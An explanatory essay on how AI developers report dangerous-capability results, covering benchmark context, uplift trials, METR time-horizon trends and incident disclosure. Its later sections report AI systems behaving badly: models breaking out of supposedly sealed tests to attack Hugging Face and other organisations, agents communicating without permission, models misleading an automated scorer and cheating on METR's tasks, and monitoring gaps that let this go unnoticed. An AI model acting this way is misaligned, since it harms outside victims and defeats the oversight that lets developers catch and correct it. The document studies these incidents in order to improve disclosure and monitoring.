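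A test score is more precise than a label, but it means little without a comparison. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest.

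This result is much more alarming, and it came from adding numbers that were already public. It may be slightly too alarming, though. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

Results from the same virology test show how a score reported without enough explanation can mislead readers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed the test to measure how well models can solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its model o3 gave results for an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. A reader would reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at this dangerous skill.

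SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer on the list. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and the older o1 scored 35%, so o3's score was about a quarter higher.

Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the highest score the easier format could measure. A model that can spot one clearly correct answer gets full marks, so knowing more about the other answers doesn't help it. In the harder format, that extra knowledge raises the score. In an invented test, each question lists five statements, and a model has to judge all five correctly to score. If it judges each statement correctly 81% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets 0.81⁵, or 35%, of the questions right. If its accuracy on each statement rises by four percentage points to 85%, its score rises by more than twice as much, to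 0.85⁵, or 44%.

| Format of the virology test | o1 | o3 | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | No change between models |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% | The newer model is clearly better |

OpenAI disclosed in its report that it used the single-answer version, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. But the report didn't explain how the choice might affect the comparison, although it clearly explained a similar change to another test. By the basic test for including a detail, the report should have included one sentence warning readers not to take the tie at face value.

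### Uplift and completion rates

Good answers on a written test don't show that a model can help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give such help, using 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the automated filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025, attempting five tasks that together represented a type of biological work someone could misuse.

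The researchers' preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

These results surprised the experts. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Those expectations would have been a poor guide for policy, and anyone can now correct them without learning how to do the tasks.

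But a completion rate doesn't show how far people got before the end. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached each step in all but one case. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. An AI model that helps beginners through most of the steps may become dangerous after a small improvement, and someone who reads only the completion rates, 5.2% against 6.6%, would miss that.

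An uplift figure can mislead just as easily, because the same trial yields several. Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives 0.79, which suggests that AI cut the success rate by about a fifth. Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing how few people had finished. It gave an uplift of 1.32 for the core tasks together, meaning that AI raised success by about a third. For a typical task of this kind, it gave 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. A journalist could honestly report that AI made people less successful or that it made them 42% more successful. A careful reader needs the range, which includes the possibility of no benefit but makes an uplift above about 2.6 unlikely.

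An uplift ratio also doesn't show how many people would have succeeded without AI. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without it, an uplift of 1.32 raises that to 8.7%, or about two more people in every hundred. If half succeed without it, the same uplift adds 16 more in every hundred. A report should therefore give both success rates along with the ratio.

The trial was also too small to offer much reassurance. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Participants may also have underused the models, since two in five of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A more practised user might have got further. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

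Readers can make these criticisms because the researchers published the design, the pass marks and the analysis code. They could do so partly because the trial used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out a dangerous project from start to finish. Experts in biosecurity, virology and national security then reviewed the risks of publication and approved it. A tester who plans for publication in this way has less to withhold later but can say less about the real danger, since success at several separate, simplified tasks doesn't show that someone could carry out a whole project.

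Testers also measure completion rates for models working alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a cyber range, or simulated computer network, that takes 32 steps to get through. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes and no retries, would finish 0.9³² of its runs, or about 3%. At 95% per step it would finish 19%, and at 98% it would finish 52%. The completion rate can therefore stay close to zero through years of steady progress and then climb fast. Testers can give earlier notice by also publishing the average number of steps a model completes, without revealing what the steps are.

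### What a number needs around it

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, groups the details readers need into six categories. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard is meant for benchmarks, though much of it also applies to trials with human participants.

| Category | What the developer should report | What readers may get wrong without it |
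|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question | They mistake knowledge of facts for the ability to plan |
| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, their format, and who or what graded the answers | They see no progress between two models when there was some |
| Model elicitation | The version tested, the safeguards in force, and how testers drew out its abilities | They take a refusal, or a half-hearted test, for a lack of ability |
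| Model performance | Typical or best scores, the margin of error and the number of runs | They treat a lucky run as a real improvement |
| Baseline performance | How well people did and under what conditions, or another comparison | They don't notice that a model matches experts |
| Interpretation of results | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, and any serious disagreement | They accept a conclusion that no result could have overturned |

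Very little of this would help an attacker, though the sample question and the elicitation techniques are riskier than the rest. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, a developer can still meet the standard by showing it to an independent party, who confirms this in the report.

The scores that confirm or rule out a danger need particular care, because a test that can do one may not be able to do the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates this with an invented multiple-choice test on which science students score 60%. Answering the questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score is inconclusive, and the developer has to test further. If a company publishes only "72%", readers can't tell whether the result is alarming or inconclusive. Under the standard, companies should also report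 whether they chose the cut-off before running the test, since a company that chooses afterwards can place it just above its model's score.

A high mark under the standard doesn't mean that a model is safe or that its tests were good. A developer can satisfy every criterion by reporting a bad test in full detail, but readers would then have enough information to see that the test was bad.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write the standard, used it to compare the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. The standard has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to a single test. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one report met it fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly.

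Each report alone did much worse than the three combined. On each report's best-documented test, OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no expert scores, and the other two companies did the reverse.

This pattern suggests that fear of helping attackers explains few of the omissions. If one company can safely publish its margin of error, so can its competitors. The scoring involved judgement, but two researchers scored most tests separately before the group agreed on a result, and the group sent its assessments to the companies for comment. The comparison covers only three reports, on models long since superseded, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed.

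All three companies left gaps, and security could explain some better than others. None published a sample question or a full account of its elicitation techniques, and either might help an attacker. But none stated clearly what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and it's hard to see how anyone could misuse that. Companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to a single score. Reed and colleagues accept this, and suggest that companies say publicly what kinds of results would worry them without promising to follow a fixed rule.

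The lack of sample questions did the most harm when the test was private. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a 33-question test about biological weapons only in broad terms. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans, or whether passing required precise technical answers or only a general summary. A high score might have meant that the model knew what is in a textbook, or that it could guide someone through a difficult project. The number of questions helps readers judge how precise the score is. If the questions are a random sample of what the testers might have asked, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

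One sample question with its dangerous parts blacked out would have resolved much of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an invented example that removes the organism, the change the question asks about and the procedure in the answer. It keeps the instruction to give a detailed plan, the list of what the answer must contain and the approximate length of each missing passage, and it notes that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. A biologist could see from this that the test requires long, practical answers, but an attacker would not learn the organism or the procedure.

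Developers also have a reason to keep their questions private, because AI models may learn the answers if the test appears online and ends up in their training data. Publishing one question out of 33 carries little of that risk. It could still create an attention hazard if it pointed to an overlooked danger, so the developer should choose a question about a danger that is already well known.

### Models with no published results

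Many developers publish no figures. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, the Indian Express reported in October 2026. For 31 of them (3.6%), it found a published safety result that it could match to the particular model. Only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813, although the companies may have tested those models privately. It didn't count general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

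A likely reason for this silence is that nobody requires companies to report these results. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess or publish risks based on what a model can do. The danger of helping attackers can't explain the silence, because a company can publish a score or a threshold label without revealing anything about the test.

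When about 95% of releases come with no safety disclosure, readers also can infer almost nothing from a missing disclosure about whether a particular model is dangerous. In the earlier example, a thin report was a warning sign because developers published detailed reports for most safe models.

The count doesn't show how far Chinese developers lag behind American companies, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the American ones. It also goes back to 2021, and many of the older models were probably too weak to be dangerous. More tellingly, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

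## Describing trends and timelines

A threshold label or test score describes a model as it is today. Testers who repeat the same measurement on each new model can also report how fast a dangerous ability is growing, and readers can use that to estimate how long they have to prepare.

The UK's AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. It later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then outpaced that. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. A hospital planning to replace its vulnerable software in two years could reasonably decide to do so sooner, without knowing what any of the tasks were.

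An attacker can't use a trend's doubling time to break into anything. He might learn from it when models will become worth trying, which is a mild attention hazard, but he could also learn that by trying each model on release. Defenders gain more from advance notice because they need months to change laws and computer systems.

### How METR measures a trend

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known trend in AI capabilities. It gives people and models the same software tasks and rates each task by how long people take. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, METR then works out how often a model succeeds at each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results. The curve can take this form:

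P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so steady doubling appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

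The comparison works only if the tasks stay the same, but measuring better models requires harder tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, and the new estimates were generally within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). Before the update, METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

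Recent trends can depend heavily on one or two models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee cites METR's estimates of three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, which amounts to two doublings in six months. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the doubling time would be about eight months, and at 66 hours, about six weeks. A line through many models is steadier, but Lee was right that these last points couldn't show whether progress had sped up.

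### Which success rate to report

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These figures give a b of about 0.58 in the formula above. If the curve still held at a 95% success rate, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that METR's chart doesn't show whether models are reliable. His objection is strong if a company is deciding whether to hand work over to a model, but weaker against a warning about attacks, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance, an attacker who tries five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, although a failed attempt might alert the target.

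Witkin notes that models have improved at a similar rate on both measures, so the choice of measure mostly changes the dates in a forecast. The gap between 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes is 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if the horizon doubles every 4.2 months. A single model can still look very different on the two measures. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but at 80% it did about as well as older models.

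### From a doubling time to a date

In early May 2026, METR's chart gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The number of doublings needed to reach eight hours, a full working day, is

log₂(480 minutes / 186 minutes) = 1.37.

Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the wait. AISI estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, which means a wait of 5.7 months. With METR's older estimate of a seven-month doubling time, the wait is 9.6 months. A regulator that needs eight months to introduce safeguards would be more than two months late on the faster estimate, but would have about seven weeks to spare on the slower one.

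The starting point matters too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the 80% chart as showing four hours for the same model, one doubling short of eight.

| Horizon in early May 2026 | Eight hours, doubling every 4.2 months | Eight hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours 6 minutes | End of October 2026 | Late February 2027 |
| 4 hours | Mid-September 2026 | Early December 2026 |

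The evidence since May weakly favours the faster rate. METR updated its chart in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so a time horizon measured on the new tasks can't strictly confirm a forecast based on the old ones.

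In his article, Naam makes a rougher check by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, into 80% horizons. He uses a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The ratios he reports imply horizons of about six hours for Google's AI and nine for OpenAI's, close to what the faster rate predicts for the autumn. However, nobody measured these horizons directly, and the conversion assumes that an old relationship between scores and horizons still holds.

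### When models outgrow the test

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more, so one extra success changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. Marcus points out that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if testers demand 80% success. Testers can therefore keep a nearly saturated test useful for a while by also reporting results at the 80% threshold.

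Scoring was a bigger problem when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It counted exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies as cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts. Another scoring method gave 71 hours.

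The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, so on a trend that doubles every 4.2 months, the scoring rule alone could shift the model's position by about 19 months. METR didn't consider any of the figures reliable, but it still judged that the model was not far ahead of others and would not enable fully automated AI research. A journalist who reported only the highest figure would have made the result sound much more dramatic than METR's own conclusion.

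### Test tasks and real work

Even a well-measured trend describes only the tasks in the test. METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check, don't involve other people or AI agents, and seldom penalise mistakes. Witkin also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. For the November update, METR added work that takes more judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

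OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) reports how often models completed tasks from its researchers' own work without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Progress was fast, but the models still failed more than half the time on work that would take a person an afternoon. Months earlier, METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

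Naam estimates that the horizon for real research tasks at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. His converted test horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the test horizons by ten would still leave them three or four times as long as the research horizons.

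Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than test-based forecasts predicted. This claim is harder to judge because researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. If they assign harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat. A developer could reduce this problem by giving every new model the same sample of old tasks.

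### Trends that only insiders can report

Outsiders can measure a model only when they have access to it, so they miss much of what happens inside the companies. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) argued that reporting particular risks and incidents is not enough, because people also need to know where the technology is heading. In November the company called for such reporting to become mandatory.

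Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models lead. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A regulator could learn from these figures that people's role in building AI systems is changing within months, while a rival would learn almost nothing about how to achieve the same automation.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in the models' judgment could look like a change in the work. People could check this by rating a random sample from both months without knowing the dates. The share also can't keep doubling at this rate for long. It rose from 1% to 26% in six months, which is 4.7 doublings, and two more would take it past 100%.

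METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for a report published in November. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress has been steady apart from one sudden jump. Someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern, the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

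Anthropic let METR publish the rate but redacted much of the explanation for it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drove the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a good reason to be more guarded about causes than rates, since a rival could copy a cause. But readers need some idea of the cause to judge whether the trend will last. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and the public can't check most of the reasoning behind that figure.

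### What OpenAI's pretraining figures tell competitors

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets at most leading developers. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks pretraining by log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions.

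OpenAI measured its models on company code that it had kept out of their training. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of L means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−L).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
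| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | New abilities that he can't predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none will exceed until they can better understand and monitor their models. He admits that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

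Microsoft soon showed how a competitor could use them. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same data and announced a score of 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. thezvi quotes the announcement in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Rivals can also see that OpenAI's scores improved sharply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. A company that had doubted whether better pretraining was worth the money might now spend more on it. This idea hazard is limited because the company would still have to discover how to improve its own score.

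Other developers can't simply publish the same measure, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 300 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 250 and scores 0.96. Both total 240 for the passage, so they predict it equally well, but the second looks worse. Microsoft, whose model divides text the same way as OpenAI's, suggested dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes instead, a measure called bits per byte.

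thezvi passes on the argument that Anthropic should release its equivalent figures, since OpenAI's decision shows that they can't be very sensitive commercially. This goes too far, because OpenAI acknowledged a cost and chose to bear it. thezvi also suggests a legal obstacle. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, when a new figure might expose it to claims that it should have told investors earlier.

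A more serious problem is that log-perplexity can miss dangerous progress. Pachocki acknowledges that it doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. In roughly the same period, METR's horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to three hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold increase. An industry limit based only on pretraining would have missed most of that increase, so developers should report log-perplexity and METR's horizon together.

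### Measured trends and personal forecasts

After watching OpenAI's models solve one mathematical problem after another, Pachocki also forecast in his essay that "as soon as 2027 we could conceivably see" a similar flood of advances in pretraining. Other people could check his log-perplexity scores by repeating the measurement, but they can't check the forecast that way. He also gave no probability for it, so it would be hard to call him wrong if 2027 passed without such a flood.

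The forecast still deserves attention because Pachocki, like many employees who warn the public, has seen models and experiments that outsiders haven't. But inside knowledge doesn't guarantee a good forecast. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected the large acceleration it found at Anthropic. Forecasters have also predicted too much progress. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the length of real tasks that models could complete by a factor of more than 100.

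An insider can make a forecast more useful by giving a measurable outcome, a date and a probability, and by explaining which parts rest on unpublished data. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits forecasts for 2026 that its writer, who later joined METR, published on 14 January that year. By February, METR's measurements had convinced the writer that the software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

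## Disclosing process failures and incidents

A process failure occurs when someone skips a promised or required safety step, such as a test, or does it late or wrongly. It is often the safest thing an insider can disclose. Unlike a forecast, which nobody can check until its date arrives, it concerns something that has already happened. Readers can judge it by comparing what the company did with what it had promised, without understanding any attack. An attacker learns that the company broke its own rule, which is of little use to him once the company is following the rule again.

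In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, during testing. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had monitors that read models' written reasoning but hadn't run them on these tests. It found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. A legislator can use this disclosure to ask which other tests ran without monitors, and a rival company can use it to check its own tests, without needing to know how the models got out.

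Readers can judge a failure this way only if the company wrote its promise down. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any significant change, with their reasons, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its framework.

A precise promise is easier to check than a general one. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. After another incident, anyone who knew when the alert came and when the pause began could tell whether OpenAI kept its promise.

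### The parts of an incident report

An incident report can be divided into six parts, which carry very different amounts of hazard.

| Part | What to publish | Where the hazard lies |
|---|---|---|
| What the company promised | The written rule and its date | Almost none, since the rule is usually public |
| What happened | The missed step and the harm, in general terms | High if it includes how the system got in or out |
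| When | The start, the first warning, the discovery and the report | Almost none once the incident is over |
| Who was affected | The number and kind of victims, who should hear the details privately | A victim's name can attract attackers before it has repaired its systems |
| Why | The general cause, and how sure the company is | High for a specific flaw that nobody has repaired |
| What changed | Finished repairs, and dates for the rest | A detailed list of repairs can reveal what is still unprotected |

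The dates are especially valuable because they reveal a lot at little risk. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that a model was communicating without permission and that models were reaching the internet when they shouldn't. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July.

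Readers can work out from these dates that OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in, and realised that its own models were involved nine days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings, and mentioned that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier that week. With that subpoena, at least one state official had started investigating before OpenAI published its technical report.

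### California's incident report

SB 53 also requires developers of frontier models (defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

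The report has four required fields:

1. The date of the incident.
2. The reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident.
3. "A short and plain statement" describing it.
4. Whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The last field matters because developers can have serious incidents before they release a model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for reporting after release, partly because audits before release may not prevent every incident. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a system that covered only released models could have missed it.

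None of the four fields requires describing a dangerous method. OpenAI could have written that models in internal testing left an environment meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems over three days in July. The form omits some harmless facts, though. It requires the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, although the 15 days run from discovery. The Office could add a field for that date and another for what the developer has changed.

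The definition of a critical safety incident is a bigger limitation. The law covers four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
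- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on that scale from the Hugging Face break-in, so only the last kind could plausibly apply, and even that is arguable. Some of the models tried to mislead the test's automated scorer about what they had done, but they don't seem to have tried to fool people. The law therefore may not have required a report on the best-known AI incident of the year.

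The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public won't see them. From 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, leaving out anything that would compromise public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. Confidentiality gives developers less reason to be vague with the state, but other companies can't learn much from the totals.

### Which events deserve a report

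*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of lessons. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

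The Forum wants precise definitions of what companies must report. It warns that broad definitions would bury serious incidents under trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead each company to report different things. It would make sharing most near-misses and early warnings voluntary. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions.

Anthropic's later experience supports the Forum's concern about volume. The company searched about 481 million records of its models' work for signs that a model had reached the internet. It explained in a later assessment that the first scan flagged 9.2 million records and closer review found only four serious incidents. A law that required a report for every flagged record would have produced more than two million reports for each serious incident.

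But the Hugging Face case also shows that when a company keeps an early warning to itself, other companies can take longer to find similar problems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in. Anthropic started searching its own records two days later, and within another day it had found three break-ins by its own models, the earliest from April. To start looking, Anthropic mainly needed to know that models in supposedly sealed tests could reach the internet. OpenAI staff had first noticed this in late May, so a general warning then might have prompted Anthropic to search almost two months sooner.

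The two companies already belonged to a suitable group, the Forum. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A model's ability to break out of a test could count as such a capability. A monitor that nobody switched on doesn't clearly fit any of the three, although other companies could learn from it at almost no risk. The Forum could add process failures as a fourth kind.

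### What the 2026 disclosures told and withheld

Anthropic announced its three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed wider failures a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, released their own report on the same break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

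| Disclosure | What it told | What it withheld or left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 26 August | Missed warnings, which monitors were off, how the models broke in, and what OpenAI changed | The name of one affected service, and the instructions it gave the models |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | How many AI agents took part, what seemed to motivate them, and the limits of the investigation | OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and passages that OpenAI redacted |
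| Anthropic, 30 July | The models involved, the number of test runs searched, the harm, and a first view of the cause | The victims' names, and most records of what the models did |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Pauses, gaps in monitoring, staff mistakes, and new rules for outside testers | Details of configuration errors that it was still correcting |

The independent investigators could say much more about the models than about the company. They estimated that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) found an unauthorised way to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal its answers, so guarding the answers more closely wouldn't remove that motive.

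However, the investigation didn't cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of who saw the early warnings and why nobody stopped the tests. OpenAI hired outside advisers to validate its key findings, but it was still reviewing its handling of the early warnings when it published.

OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the models, which is harder to justify. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the test comes with standard instructions, which companies can use as they are or change. OpenAI didn't respond to her question about them. It could at least have said whether it told the models which systems were off limits. Anthropic disclosed that its instructions had set no such limits, and it now asks outside testers to state such limits in every test. Any company that runs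 similar tests can act on this disclosure, and it's hard to see how an attacker could use it.

Anthropic had a better reason to withhold its victims' names. It tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two when it published three days later. Naming the third could have drawn attackers to an organisation that didn't yet know about the problem. Anthropic still disclosed that a model had obtained several hundred rows of data from one organisation, and that harmful software from another model had run on 15 outside systems.

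### When "misconfiguration" hides the cause

In its July announcement, Anthropic said a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access. It mostly blamed the test setup rather than the models' behaviour, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A company that accepted this explanation could have disconnected its own test machines and considered the problem solved.

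In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. The company had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuit of their tasks.

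It also became less confident about a reassuring detail it had highlighted in July, that its newest model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. In most of the later replays, the same model continued.

An incident at the UK's AISI also casts doubt on whether misconfiguration was the whole problem. AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic notes that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain those actions.

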